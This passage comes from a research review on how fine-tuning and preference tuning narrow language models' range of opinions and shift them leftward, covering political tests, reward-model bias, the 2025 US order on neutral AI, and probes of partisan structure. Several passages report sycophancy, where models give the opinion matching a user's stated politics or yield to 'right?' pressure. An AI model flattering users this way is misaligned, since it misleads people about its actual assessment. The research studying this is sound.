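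On balance, supervised fine-tuning often removes much of the variety before DPO begins, and how much DPO then removes depends on what is left and what the preference comparisons reward. None of these studies measures how often a particular minority opinion still appears after each stage of a released model's training, which would settle the question.

### From open models to the frontier

DPO on Olmo 3 also doesn't directly test what happens when human raters disagree. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* explains that 125,000 of the DPO comparisons pair an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a very small Qwen model, with the large model's answer labeled as better. Language models judged another 125,000. A company that relies more on human raters could get different results from the same method.

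Outsiders can't check how much variety closed models lose in tuning without access to the pretrained versions. The stage-by-stage results above come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the strongest models in *SimBench* date from the first half of 2025. Developers have since replaced those *SimBench* models several times.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested whether adding "right?" to a question made 106 models more likely to agree. Recent frontier models resisted this pressure, but no checkpoint from the open OLMo, Tülu or Nemotron pipelines did. The open models behaved like older models in the test, which suggests that frontier developers have added some training that the open recipes lack. The study can't show what that training is, and nobody knows whether it also affects the variety of opinions. Findings about variety in open models may therefore not apply to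 frontier models.

*SimBench* scores rose with model size, and rose faster for tuned models. If this trend has continued, today's larger models can probably estimate public disagreement better than those of 2025, but their own answers aren't necessarily more varied.

It is also unclear what difference reasoning makes, although many leading models now reason before they answer. In the experiment with Democratic and Republican answers, reasoning brought the models close to the proportions in their training data. In *SimBench*, more reasoning made almost no difference, raising o4-mini's score from 27.8 to 29.0 and lowering Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 40.8 to 39.5. Turning off reasoning in Olmo 3 Think didn't restore the lost variety either.

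Narrowing has appeared in many model families and on very different tasks, so the frontier models of 2026 probably show some of it too. But the 2025 figures are a poor guide to how much variety these models have lost, and they can't show which stage of a company's private training caused the loss.

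## Which way opinions shift, and what causes the shift

A model's opinions can become less varied without moving left or right, but the usual complaint about direction is that tuning moves them left. This can mean left of the pretrained model, the public or the midpoint of a political test, and a model can be left of one and right of another. Only the comparison with the pretrained model directly shows the effect of tuning.

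If tuning does move models left, the shift could have several causes. The pretraining text might already lean left, and tuning might make that lean more visible. Raters might prefer left-wing answers, or the developer's instructions might favour them. Training a model to be truthful or helpful might also change its politics as a side effect. Several of these causes could operate together, but they need different remedies. For example, hiring more conservative raters would do little about a lean that came from the pretraining text.

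### Political leanings before and after tuning

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, had a language model write statements that a liberal, a conservative or a follower of some religion would agree with, and had people check a sample. They then asked models of seven sizes, with different amounts of RLHF, whether they agreed with the statements. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?*, RLHF made the models more likely to agree with both liberal and conservative statements, but the increase was larger for liberal ones, so the models shifted left overall.

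Suppose RLHF raises a model's agreement with liberal statements from 40% to 70%, and with conservative ones from 40% to 55%. The model has moved left by 15 points, but it has also become more likely to agree with statements in general, so the 30-point rise for liberal statements overstates the shift to the left. The researchers suspected that models were telling users what they wanted to hear. In a separate test, they described the user as a liberal or a conservative, and the larger models tended to give the matching opinion. But the amount of RLHF made little difference to this tendency, so it doesn't easily explain why RLHF raised agreement with both sides.

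The study is dated. Its largest model had 52 billion parameters, and all the models came from one company, which had trained them for helpfulness but not harmlessness.

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models from many developers, ten times each. On the Political Compass, which runs from −10 to 10 on both scales, the models averaged −3.7 on economic questions (left of centre) and −4.2 on social ones (towards the libertarian end). Most of the other tests also placed them left of centre, though the Nolan Test classified most of them as moderates. Five pretrained models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the centre.

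The pretrained models scored close to the centre, but so did random answers to the same tests, so these scores don't show that tuning created the lean. The pretrained models failed to give a usable answer 42% of the time, compared with 11% for the conversational models. When they did seem to answer, software matched their replies to the tests' options, but its choices agreed with a human reader's only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for the conversational models. Rozado therefore calls the results for pretrained models inconclusive. They might have had no lean, or a lean hidden by incoherent answers.

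Political tests have well-known weaknesses even for tuned models, so Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, added three measures based on the models' free writing. He counted phrases that one party in Congress uses much more than the other, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans. He also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify policy recommendations as left-wing, centrist or right-wing, and to judge whether descriptions of 290 public figures were favourable. He checked the phrase count on a million news articles from 48 outlets, where it correlated at 0.80 with an independent rating of each outlet's bias.

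On all three measures, the pretrained models leaned slightly left and the conversational models leaned further left. When he combined these measures with three political tests, every pretrained model scored as less biased than every ordinary conversational one. These results are better evidence of a leftward shift than the tests alone, because the pretrained models no longer look neutral and the conversational models are further left on every measure.

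The size of the shift is much less certain. If half of a pretrained model's text is incoherent and has no political content, a real lean of 10 points will appear as 5, and tuning could seem to double the lean just by making the model coherent. GPT-4o-mini may also lean one way, which could affect where it puts the centre. Rozado acknowledges that Democratic phrases may simply be more common in everyday English. His combined index averages standardised scores, so it can rank models but doesn't measure how far any of them is from the American public.

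### Slant in more recent models

The models in that comparison date from 2024 or earlier. *IssueBench* tested newer models and found them closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on a subset of issues. *POW* also tested newer models and found that most took left-leaning positions by default.

Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which also used open-ended requests, found much less slant in most of the models it covered. Both results can be true, because a model may write equally good essays for either side on request and still favour one side when the user names an issue without saying which side to take.

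A single figure for a model's "bias" therefore doesn't separate how evenly the model helps with each side of an issue on request from how it slants when the user mentions no side. The first matters to a student preparing both sides of a debate, and the second to someone who asks for a briefing on immigration. Both kinds of test would need matched pretrained models to show how much of the slant came from tuning.

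### The training text

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, compared tuned models with large collections of training text, using 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. In one case, the court ruled that states couldn't ban religious gatherings during the Covid pandemic. A survey found that 53.6% of Americans agreed, including 77.4% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats.

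The researchers asked eight tuned models about each case 30 times and recorded how often they supported the court's decision. They then used keywords to find documents about the same issues in five collections of text. Another model, Llama 3 70B, scored each document from 1 (strongly against the decision) to 5 (strongly for it), and the researchers used the average score as a measure of each collection's opinion.

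Two tuned OLMo models gave the clearest results because their pretraining text, Dolma, is public. Their support for the decisions correlated with the support expressed in Dolma at 0.57 and 0.63. Most models' support did not correlate significantly with that of the American public, Democrats or Republicans. GPT-4o and both OLMo models matched three of the text collections significantly more closely than they matched the human groups.

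A correlation of 0.63 means that variation between cases in the text can account for about 40% of the variation in the model's answers. This is a substantial link for models that have already been post-trained. But a correlation does not change if every answer shifts by the same amount. If support for three decisions is 30%, 50% and 70% in the text, and 10%, 30% and 50% in the model's answers, the correlation is perfect even though the model's figures are 20 points lower each time. Tuning could therefore have moved the OLMo models far to the left without lowering the correlation.

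There are other reasons for caution. Only the OLMo models were known to have trained on the collection used for comparison. For the other models, researchers had to use public collections as approximations. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with one of these approximations and at 0.48 with Democrats, but the difference isn't significant, and with only 32 cases, chance can have a large effect. The document scores also agreed only moderately well with human judgements, at 0.68 in a sample of 80. Xu and colleagues tested no pretrained models, so their results suggest where tuned models get their pattern of opinions but can't show what tuning added.

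Tuning could turn a small lean in the pretraining text into a large one if it makes a model's answers less varied. Suppose a pretrained model supports a minimum-wage increase in 60% of its answers. Tuning could raise that to 95% even if no rater or developer favoured the increase. Liu, Xu and colleagues saw this kind of exaggeration when they trained models on Democratic and Republican answers. The same process should also exaggerate conservative leans, so it can explain an overall shift to the left only if the text leans left on more issues than it leans right.

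### The raters

Early preference tuning relied on few people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples, compare answers and help evaluate InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI recruited them through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It tested applicants on how well they could spot harmful answers and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups.

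OpenAI's other projects of the period used similarly small groups. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a voluntary survey that 21 of its raters answered. The respondents varied in age, nationality and education, but were more likely to be White and American. *WebGPT* (2021) reports using 56 contractors, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree. Five of them provided about half the data, so a table of all 56 contractors' backgrounds would show little about whose judgements trained the model.

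Data workers in the United States are still highly educated. In a survey by Oxford Economics (2025), published by Scale AI, 84% had a bachelor's degree or higher, twice the share in the American workforce. The survey covered all data annotation, which includes much more than comparing chatbot answers.

In OpinionQA, the tuned model text-davinci-003 matched liberals and well-educated people best. This correlation doesn't establish that educated raters were responsible, though they are a natural explanation, because OpenAI chose the pretraining text, wrote the instructions and set the entrance test as well as choosing the raters. The test could matter as much as the raters' own politics. A conservative who passed it would have shown that they could judge answers by OpenAI's standard, and might then have rated answers much as a liberal colleague did.

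A proper test of whether raters' politics cause the shift would be to show the same answers to liberal and conservative raters under identical instructions, tune one copy of a pretrained model on each group's judgements, and compare the copies. If both copies were equally far to the left of the pretrained model, the raters' politics could hardly be the cause.

Raters can influence a model's politics only if the answers they compare differ politically. In the two datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used, the answers usually didn't. Raters' politics may therefore have a large effect with some datasets and almost none with others.

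Human raters may not be the cause of the shift in some recent open models, such as Olmo 3, because the developers relied on language models to compare replies. Those language models can still pass on opinions from their own training. Rozado suggests that developers may also have copied ChatGPT's lean by training other models on its replies, but he doubts that this could explain every model he tested.

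### What a rating measures

Raters may not have the political preferences that this discussion has so far assumed their ratings reveal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings are more like answers to survey questions on subjects the respondent has never thought about. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people often answer such questions anyway, and may answer differently when asked again. Other people have relevant values but form an opinion on the spot, influenced by the question's wording.

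The researchers compared ratings that the same person gave to very similar material. In PRISM, the collection of conversations on values and controversies, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 36% did. One PRISM rater gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. One PluriHarms rater gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems a score of 100 and later gave a differently worded version a score of 0.

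The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, so these errors do not appear to be random. Random errors would blur the difference between answers without favouring any side. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. A developer's choice of which raters to keep can therefore change what counts as harmful, even if nobody considers the raters' politics. The raters' demographic and ideological traits explained little or nothing about how consistent they were.

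The inconsistent raters' tolerance may not be a sincere view, because someone who answers carelessly will pull the average for an obviously harmful request towards the middle of the scale. The test of wording used only seven pairs of prompts, four of which were meant to differ in harmfulness, and the researchers did not check whether removing raters changes a trained model. Their results are a good reason to doubt that every vote expresses a political value, but they can't explain a lean to the left.

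Instructions can also change ratings. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare routes through a simple game in which a vehicle gained or lost points. They taught some participants to judge a route by the points it collected, and others by how close its decisions came to the best available. Each group's preferences moved significantly towards the rule it had learned, although the game's scoring stayed the same. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker and less predictable effects. The groups usually had about ten people each, and comparing routes in a game is very different from judging an answer about abortion.

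Still, the experiment shows why a rater's preference and a developer's instructions are hard to separate. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) describes RLHF as a mixture of survey research and content moderation, because companies ask people for their judgements but first tell them what good behaviour is. After reviewing OpenAI's technical reports and product documents since 2017, the researchers conclude that current disclosure is too poor for outsiders to assess whether the models are pluralistic.

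### Developers' instructions

A developer can deliberately and cheaply change a model's politics. Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 32,000 passages from right-leaning magazines and authors, along with conservative answers that GPT-3.5 had written, and the model moved to the right on the political tests. Fine-tuning on a similar amount of left-leaning material moved it left. A third version, meant to reconcile the two sides, ended up nearer the centre.

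These models show that supervised fine-tuning could have produced the lean, but not that companies used it for that purpose. Rozado warns against reading his results as evidence of deliberate bias, and suggests that raters' instructions or prevailing cultural norms might produce the lean unintentionally. For example, a model might generalise from an instruction to avoid demeaning groups of people and give more liberal answers on immigration, even though the instruction isn't about immigration policy.

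Such a shared influence would explain the similarity between companies better than separate decisions to promote the same politics would, but shared training text would explain it equally well. Under the rules now published, models should present several perspectives on contested questions, but those rules can't establish what unpublished rules contained in 2022 or 2023.

### Training for truth or helpfulness

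In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for political bias. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

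The researchers then trained new reward models without ordinary preferences, teaching them only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets of scientific, encyclopaedic and everyday facts, and removed the few political examples they found. The reward models still favoured the left-leaning statements in 11 of the 12 combinations of three model sizes and four datasets. Larger models usually leaned further left.

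The direction depended on the topic. Each number in the table is the overall effect in the researchers' statistical analysis plus the effect for that topic. A negative number means the left-leaning statement scored higher. The two columns come from different models with different scoring scales, so sizes can be compared only within a column.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on truthfulness |
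|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

A left-leaning statement on climate change may contain more accurate science, and scoring it higher would then not be a mistake. This is harder to argue for statements on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. The truth-trained models also preferred conservative statements on the death penalty and taxes, which would be unexpected if truthfulness simply favoured the left.

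Style is another possible cause. If false statements and conservative ones both used more negative words, for instance, a reward model might confuse the two. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple model that uses only short runs of words. It reproduced the lean on the everyday facts, which language models had written, but not on the other three datasets, where the researchers could not identify the cause. Since the training data had almost no political content, the models had probably learned during pretraining to associate certain political positions with the sort of writing that is accurate.

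RLHF can magnify even small differences in reward. But Fulay and colleagues did not tune a language model with their reward models, the largest of which had 6.9 billion parameters. They also scored isolated statements, whereas a chatbot's answer may qualify a claim or give both sides. The study identifies a possible cause of a leftward shift but does not measure how much of any chatbot's shift that cause explains.

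Training for helpfulness could shift opinions in much the same way. The models tested by Perez and colleagues moved left after training for helpfulness alone, so the shift didn't require rules against harmful content. Astral Codex Ten proposes that the models learned to answer as a nice, helpful person would, and that their training text associates such people with particular opinions. This might also explain why the models moved towards Buddhism, which raters are unlikely to have rewarded. The theory fits the results, but the study didn't test it directly. A direct test could check whether the opinions that increased most were those the pretrained model associated with nice, helpful people.

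On both accounts, tuning causes the shift and pretraining determines its political direction. This would explain how so many companies' models could develop a lean without partisan raters or instructions. It also makes it partly misleading to ask whether the pretraining text or the tuning is to blame, because neither would have produced the same lean alone.

### The US order on neutral AI

The US government has treated political slant as a defect in the language models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because a model breaks the rules, the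 supplier may have to pay for removing the model.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling federal agencies to put the order's requirements in their contracts and to update their purchasing procedures by March 2026. The order covers federal purchases, so it doesn't directly regulate what a company offers the public, though a company may prefer to sell everyone the same model.

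The order requires models to be truthful where a question has a true answer and neutral elsewhere, rather than to match the opinions of the pretrained model or the public. Fulay and colleagues' results suggest that these two requirements may sometimes conflict, because training for accuracy can produce a political lean. The order's ban on partisan judgements also depends on intention, so a model that leaned left only because of associations in its training text might comply, even though it would give a conservative user the same answers as a deliberately biased one.

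Conservative critics have a reasonable complaint whatever the cause, because several kinds of measurement have found the same lean in models from competing companies. Rozado warns that this could narrow the range of opinion in society and divide people into those who trust AI and those who see it as a tool of manipulation. A government that uses such models to draft documents or advise citizens has a particular duty to people on both sides.

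Critics on the left have reasonable objections too. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and calling it dogma takes a side in a political dispute. A supplier that fears losing contracts might weaken accurate answers about climate change or discrimination to avoid seeming partisan. A leftward score also doesn't mean that tuning serves the people the left cares about most. In OpinionQA, OpenAI's tuning made its models' opinions less similar to those of Americans with low incomes and little schooling, and similarity fell more for these groups than for the well-off and highly educated.

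An agency could reduce the conflict by testing factual and moral questions separately. It could require models to answer correctly when asked how much the climate has warmed, and to treat arguments about who should pay to limit further warming equally. Questions such as whether raising the minimum wage would reduce employment are harder, because the parties disagree about the evidence as well as the values.

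## Whether tuning erases the earlier distribution or only stops the model sampling from it

A tuned model that opposes compulsory voting in 99 replies out of 100 may still be able to report that 40% of people support it. If tuned models generally keep such information about public opinion, the distortion is in their behaviour and not their knowledge.

That would narrow the critics' complaint but not answer it, because someone who asks for an opinion would still get the same one every time. But researchers could learn about public disagreement by asking the tuned model for percentages. If tuning had erased the information, asking a different question would not recover it, and developers would have to retrain the model.

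Defenders of tuning would also count erasure as a harm, since they want an assistant to describe disagreement accurately. The claim that tuning moves disagreement into single answers, each covering several views, depends even more on the model still knowing those views, since it can't summarise what it has lost. If that knowledge survives, people who doubt the tests would also have a stronger case, because the amount of disagreement researchers find would depend on how they ask. If tuning erased it, they should see the loss whichever method they use.

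### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o how often to give each answer, then asked it for one answer in each of 200 separate requests. When they told it to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, it chose A every time, and when they swapped the percentages, it chose B every time. They also asked for 1 and 5 equally often and never 2, 3 or 4, and it chose 1 every time.

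It also repeated itself when the researchers gave no percentages. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of replies. When told to avoid 42, it gave 37 in 52% of replies.

Raising the sampling temperature could not have fixed this. In the 70/30 task, the model gave B a probability of less than one in a million. Recovering a 70/30 split would have taken a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's maximum is 2. The model also gave A a higher probability when the prompt included the percentages than when it didn't.

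Yet GPT-4o described the same kinds of distribution almost perfectly. Across five target distributions, its average error (total variation distance) was 0.52 when it gave one answer at a time and 0.03 when it wrote out percentages or a list of 20 answers. Seven other single-answer prompts, including one that described how lopsided its earlier answers had been, reduced the error to 0.43 at best. The items in the lists came in nearly the same order each time, which suggests that the model was composing a list with the right totals rather than sampling each item. The error was large again when the researchers asked for a list of one answer.

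However, the prompt included the targets, so the model could describe them by doing little more than copying. These tasks show that a tuned model can fail to make choices that match stated percentages, but they don't test whether it retains anything from pretraining.

Survey questions are a better test, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Jang and colleagues put 100 OpinionQA questions to GPT-4o while it played 100 personas, described by traits such as age, income and party. The pooled answers had an error of 0.46 against the Pew results. The error was 0.22 when they asked the model once per question what percentage of the public chose each answer. Matching the personas to the people who had answered each question did not make the pooled answers more accurate.

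Across the 100 questions, GPT-4o's errors with personas were almost unrelated to its errors in describing public opinion, with a correlation of 0.008. If poor information about public opinion had caused its lopsided answers, it should have done worst with personas on the questions it described worst. The near-zero correlation is good evidence that the model has information about disagreement that its single answers don't reflect, though that information is still rough, with an error of 0.22.

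Some of that information also appeared in single answers when the researchers varied the order of the options and the phrasing of the question, then pooled the results. This reduced GPT-4o's error from 0.46 to 0.36. In two Qwen models, the pooled answers moved closer to the percentages that the same model had stated, and ended up nearer to those than to an even split. Reordering can create false variety, which would have pushed the answers towards an even split. The differences between GPT-4o's Democratic and Republican personas also became more like those between real Democrats and Republicans.

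### The same tasks before and after tuning

Jang and colleagues compared pretrained and tuned versions of three models on five tasks with stated percentages. After tuning, the average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. Mistral's developers describe its tuning as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so the error can rise without preference tuning.

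A model that always gave the most likely answer would have an error of 0.54 on these tasks. Tuned Qwen2.5 had the same error as such a model on every task, so its answers had lost almost all their variety. But a model that ignored the percentages and split its answers evenly would have an error of 0.18, slightly better than any of the pretrained models. The pretrained models were therefore also poor at following the instructions, and much of their advantage could come from giving varied answers. Tuning generally increased the error, but on the 70/30 task it reduced Llama's from 0.15 to 0.02.

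Tuning did not remove Llama's ability to describe these distributions. When Jang and colleagues asked it for lists of 20 answers, the average error was about 0.08 before tuning and 0.06 after.

In the single-answer tasks, the researchers had prompted the pretrained model with three worked examples and the tuned model in a chat format. To rule out the prompt as the cause, they subtracted each pretrained model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from those of its tuned version and called the result the tuning update. They then added different fractions of the update to the pretrained model and tested every mixture with the same prompt. For OLMo 2, the update covered only supervised fine-tuning.

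| Share of the update added | Qwen2.5: average error | Qwen2.5: probability of top answer | OLMo 2: average error | OLMo 2: probability of top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (pretrained) | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 75% | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 100% (tuned) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 125% | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.55 |

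Qwen2.5's error more than doubled with tuning at full strength, and moving the weights beyond those of the released model made both models worse. Since only the weights varied, the chat format can't be the main cause. It may add to the error, though, since tuned Qwen2.5 had an error of 0.54 in its usual format. More training doesn't necessarily raise the error, since Qwen2.5-Coder had an error of 0.17 after trillions of further tokens of ordinary pretraining.

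The experiment links the failure to tuning, but it can't show that the tuned model still contains the earlier distribution. Removing the whole update restores the pretrained model, and a researcher needs a copy of that model's weights to do it.

Larger models also fail this way, though to different degrees. On the same five tasks, the average error was 0.29 for GPT-5.4 and 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both described the distributions almost perfectly. When asked 200 times for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 every time, while GPT-5.4's most common choice made up only 11% of its replies. Neither model has a public pretrained version, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much of this failure came from tuning.

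### Partisan structure inside Llama 3.1

A model may also contain information that doesn't appear in its answers. Researchers look for this information with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a weighted sum of the internal numbers the model computes while processing it.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on tuned Llama 3.1 8B using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The best probe scored a Republican tweet above a Democratic one about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right for 64.4% of tweets.

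Tam takes the gap as evidence that the model encodes more about partisanship than its answers show, but notes that the two figures measure different things. Many tweets have no partisan content, such as a senator's yearly "Happy Festivus", and these lower the model's accuracy but don't affect the probe's score in the same way. The probe was also trained on labelled tweets, while the model answered without any examples. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from these differences, not from partisan information missing from the model's answers.

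The probe's weights define a partisan direction, and texts with positive scores along it fall on the Republican side. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam scored 84 unfinished sentences, most of them about politics, history or science, using Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning. The pretrained model's scores ran from −0.500 to 1.253 and the tuned model's from −0.011 to 0.388, so the range shrank more than fourfold.

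The model's text also changed after tuning. The pretrained model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", but wrote that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people". It completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own voice. The tuned model called abortion access a complex and sensitive topic and set out arguments on each side, described Medicare for All neutrally, and listed the foundation's positions. The two versions gave similar advice on how to cook a steak.

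These examples show the pretrained model taking different sides on different prompts, but they don't show whether its opinions vary on a single question. A researcher would need many completions of the abortion sentence to find out how often the model takes each side.

The scores are even harder to interpret, because Tam learned the partisan direction from the tuned model and warns against reading the pretrained model's scores on it as partisan. That reading would require a separate probe trained on the pretrained model. The wider range before tuning might reflect differences in style or subject as well as politics. It also depends heavily on the Heritage Foundation sentence, which scored almost five standard deviations above the pretrained model's average. The standard deviation is less sensitive to one extreme prompt, but it still fell by more than a factor of three with tuning, from 0.235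 to 0.070.

Even for the tuned model, a score doesn't reliably show the opinion in a reply. The model's average score on the 84 prompts was 0.169, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet (0.080), although Tam describes its replies as balanced. She traces most of the offset to a constant introduced by analysing the model with congressional tweets. A smaller part came from the model's formal, numbered style, which was more common in Republican tweets.

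Tam also separated the model's internal activity into thousands of features and identified five that responded to recognisable political arguments, such as attacks on President Biden. Some were active on a few of the 84 prompts in the pretrained model, but none was active on any prompt in the tuned model. The feature labels are approximate, since a feature Tam associated with social justice also responded to prompts about healthy breakfasts and buying a car.

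Her conclusion is that the underlying partisan structure remains after tuning but no longer has much influence on what the model writes.

### Stating shares and holding views

A model could recognise partisan writing without any information about how many people agree with it. A probe that separates Republican from Democratic tweets therefore can't show that the model has kept a 60/40 split of opinion on compulsory voting after tuning.

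Stated percentages are closer to an opinion distribution, but they may describe the public's opinions rather than the pretrained model's. Suppose a pretrained model supports a policy in 60% of its answers, while 45% of the public supports it. If the tuned version states the public's share as 45%, it is right about the public, but its answer doesn't show whether tuning preserved the earlier 60%. It might have learned the 45% from a news report about a poll. To test for the earlier distribution, a researcher would have to compare what the tuned model can state or reproduce with the pretrained model's own answers to the same questions. Neither Jang and colleagues nor Tam did this.

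The survey results from Jang and colleagues also come only from tuned models, so they can't show whether tuning made the models' information about public opinion better or worse. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the pretrained and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and found that the tuned one estimated the public's answers slightly more accurately. This is the most direct evidence against erasure, at least for knowledge of public opinion.

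Research on other kinds of knowledge suggests the same. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that models store simple facts, such as which country a city is in, in nearly the same places before and after tuning. The pretrained model's representations of these facts almost always still worked in the tuned model, but the tuned model's often failed in the pretrained one, so tuning had also added new representations. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found that OLMo 3's representations of traits such as sycophancy form early in pretraining and persist through later training.

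*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such results. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this theory, the characters behind Llama's partisan completions could survive tuning even though users normally see only the assistant. But even if they survive, the model may no longer produce them in their earlier proportions. A prompt can make a pretrained model write balanced answers, but this doesn't show whether the earlier spread of opinions survives tuning, because the prompt recovers the tuned behaviour instead.

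There is also evidence that tuning affects more than a model's default way of answering. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that current post-training can make models worse at adjusting to information in the prompt. If a tuned model responds less to examples of how a group thinks, changing the prompt may recover only part of what it lost. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* argues that changing how a model is prompted or sampled can't solve the problem alone, because the narrowing is in the weights and remained when reasoning was turned off. Jang and colleagues restored some diversity by varying the prompt, but GPT-4o's answers were still much less accurate than the percentages it stated.

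I therefore think tuned models keep a good deal of information about how people disagree, but how much of the pretrained model's own distribution they keep is unknown. The difference between erased and unexpressed information hardly matters to someone who simply asks the assistant what it thinks, because neither can broaden the answer.

It is also uncertain whether these findings hold for larger models. Tam studied one model with 8 billion parameters, and the matched pairs in the sampling experiments had 7 or 8 billion. Larger tuned models in *SimBench* were better at estimating how people divide, but *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that the loss of variety in meaning after tuning can get worse as models grow. The gap between the disagreement a model can describe and the disagreement its own answers show may therefore be wider in large models than in the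 small ones that researchers can compare before and after tuning.

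## Whether one model can be both an assistant and a stand-in for a population

Someone who asks a model about compulsory voting may want advice, an estimate of how the public would answer, or a set of speeches for and against. These requests call for different distributions of answers, so narrowing the model's answers to help with one can make it worse at another.

### Three uses of a model

A person who wants advice from an assistant reads one answer. If it is accurate and fair, it matters little to them whether other people get different answers, so the argument against imitating the training data is strongest for assistants. But narrowing the range of opinions becomes a fault when answers leave out reasonable views or always favor the same side.

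An assistant also needs a realistic idea of what its user might want. *Spectrum Tuning* points out that an agent acting for someone should go ahead when it has good reason to be confident about that person's preferences and ask when it doesn't. A model that is overconfident about those preferences will ask too rarely.

A researcher simulating a survey needs the model to give each answer as often as the population does, including mistaken and offensive answers. The model's answers can be too uniform or too varied. If 90% of people support a policy, a model that always supports it has a total variation distance of 0.10 from the population, while a model that splits its answers evenly has a distance of 0.40. Consistent with this, *SimBench* found that tuning helped most on questions where people largely agreed.

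Drafting text in many voices has different requirements again. Suppose a teacher wants 20 invented letters to a newspaper about a new bypass, for a class to discuss. Each letter should sound like a real person, and together they should cover many positions, but they needn't match public opinion. Narrowing the range of opinions is a fault for this purpose. Matching a survey wouldn't fix it, because if each letter's view were drawn at random in proportion to public opinion, a view held by 5% of the public would be missing from the set about 36% of the time.

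### Survey simulation

The idea of using a model in place of survey respondents goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues' *Out of One, Many* (2022). They argued that GPT-3 had many political biases, not one, and that giving it a description of a person could bring out the opinions typical of similar people. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately a model reproduces the relationships between people's ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds.

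The researchers' method, silicon sampling, starts with real survey respondents. They turned each respondent's details, such as ideology, party, race, sex, income and age, into a short first-person backstory that ended where an answer should begin. GPT-3 completed the text, and the researchers treated the completions as the answers of a new sample.

The backstories are meant to correct for who writes on the internet. Suppose a model supports a policy 70% of the time when it plays graduates and 40% when it plays other people. If graduates wrote 60% of its training text, its overall support without backstories might be 58%. In a country where 35% of adults are graduates, backstories in that proportion would give 50.5%. The correction works only if the 70% and the 40% are accurate, because changing the mix of groups can't fix a wrong distribution of opinion within a group.

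In one test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as people had done in an earlier survey. The researchers showed 7,675 lists written by people or GPT-3 to 2,873 judges, who thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's came from a human.

That result meets one of the four criteria that Argyle and colleagues set for algorithmic fidelity. The other three are that readers can infer the backstory from the answer, that the answer follows naturally from the backstory, and that the links between backgrounds and opinions match those in human data. A model could write convincing lists and still get the share of people who hold each opinion wrong. The researchers asked for repeated evidence in each subject area, and suggested using silicon samples to explore hypotheses before paying for a study with people.

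The method treats each reply as one random draw from a group's opinions. Jang and colleagues found that tuned models often give the same reply every time, so the method is riskier with a tuned model than with a pretrained one like GPT-3.

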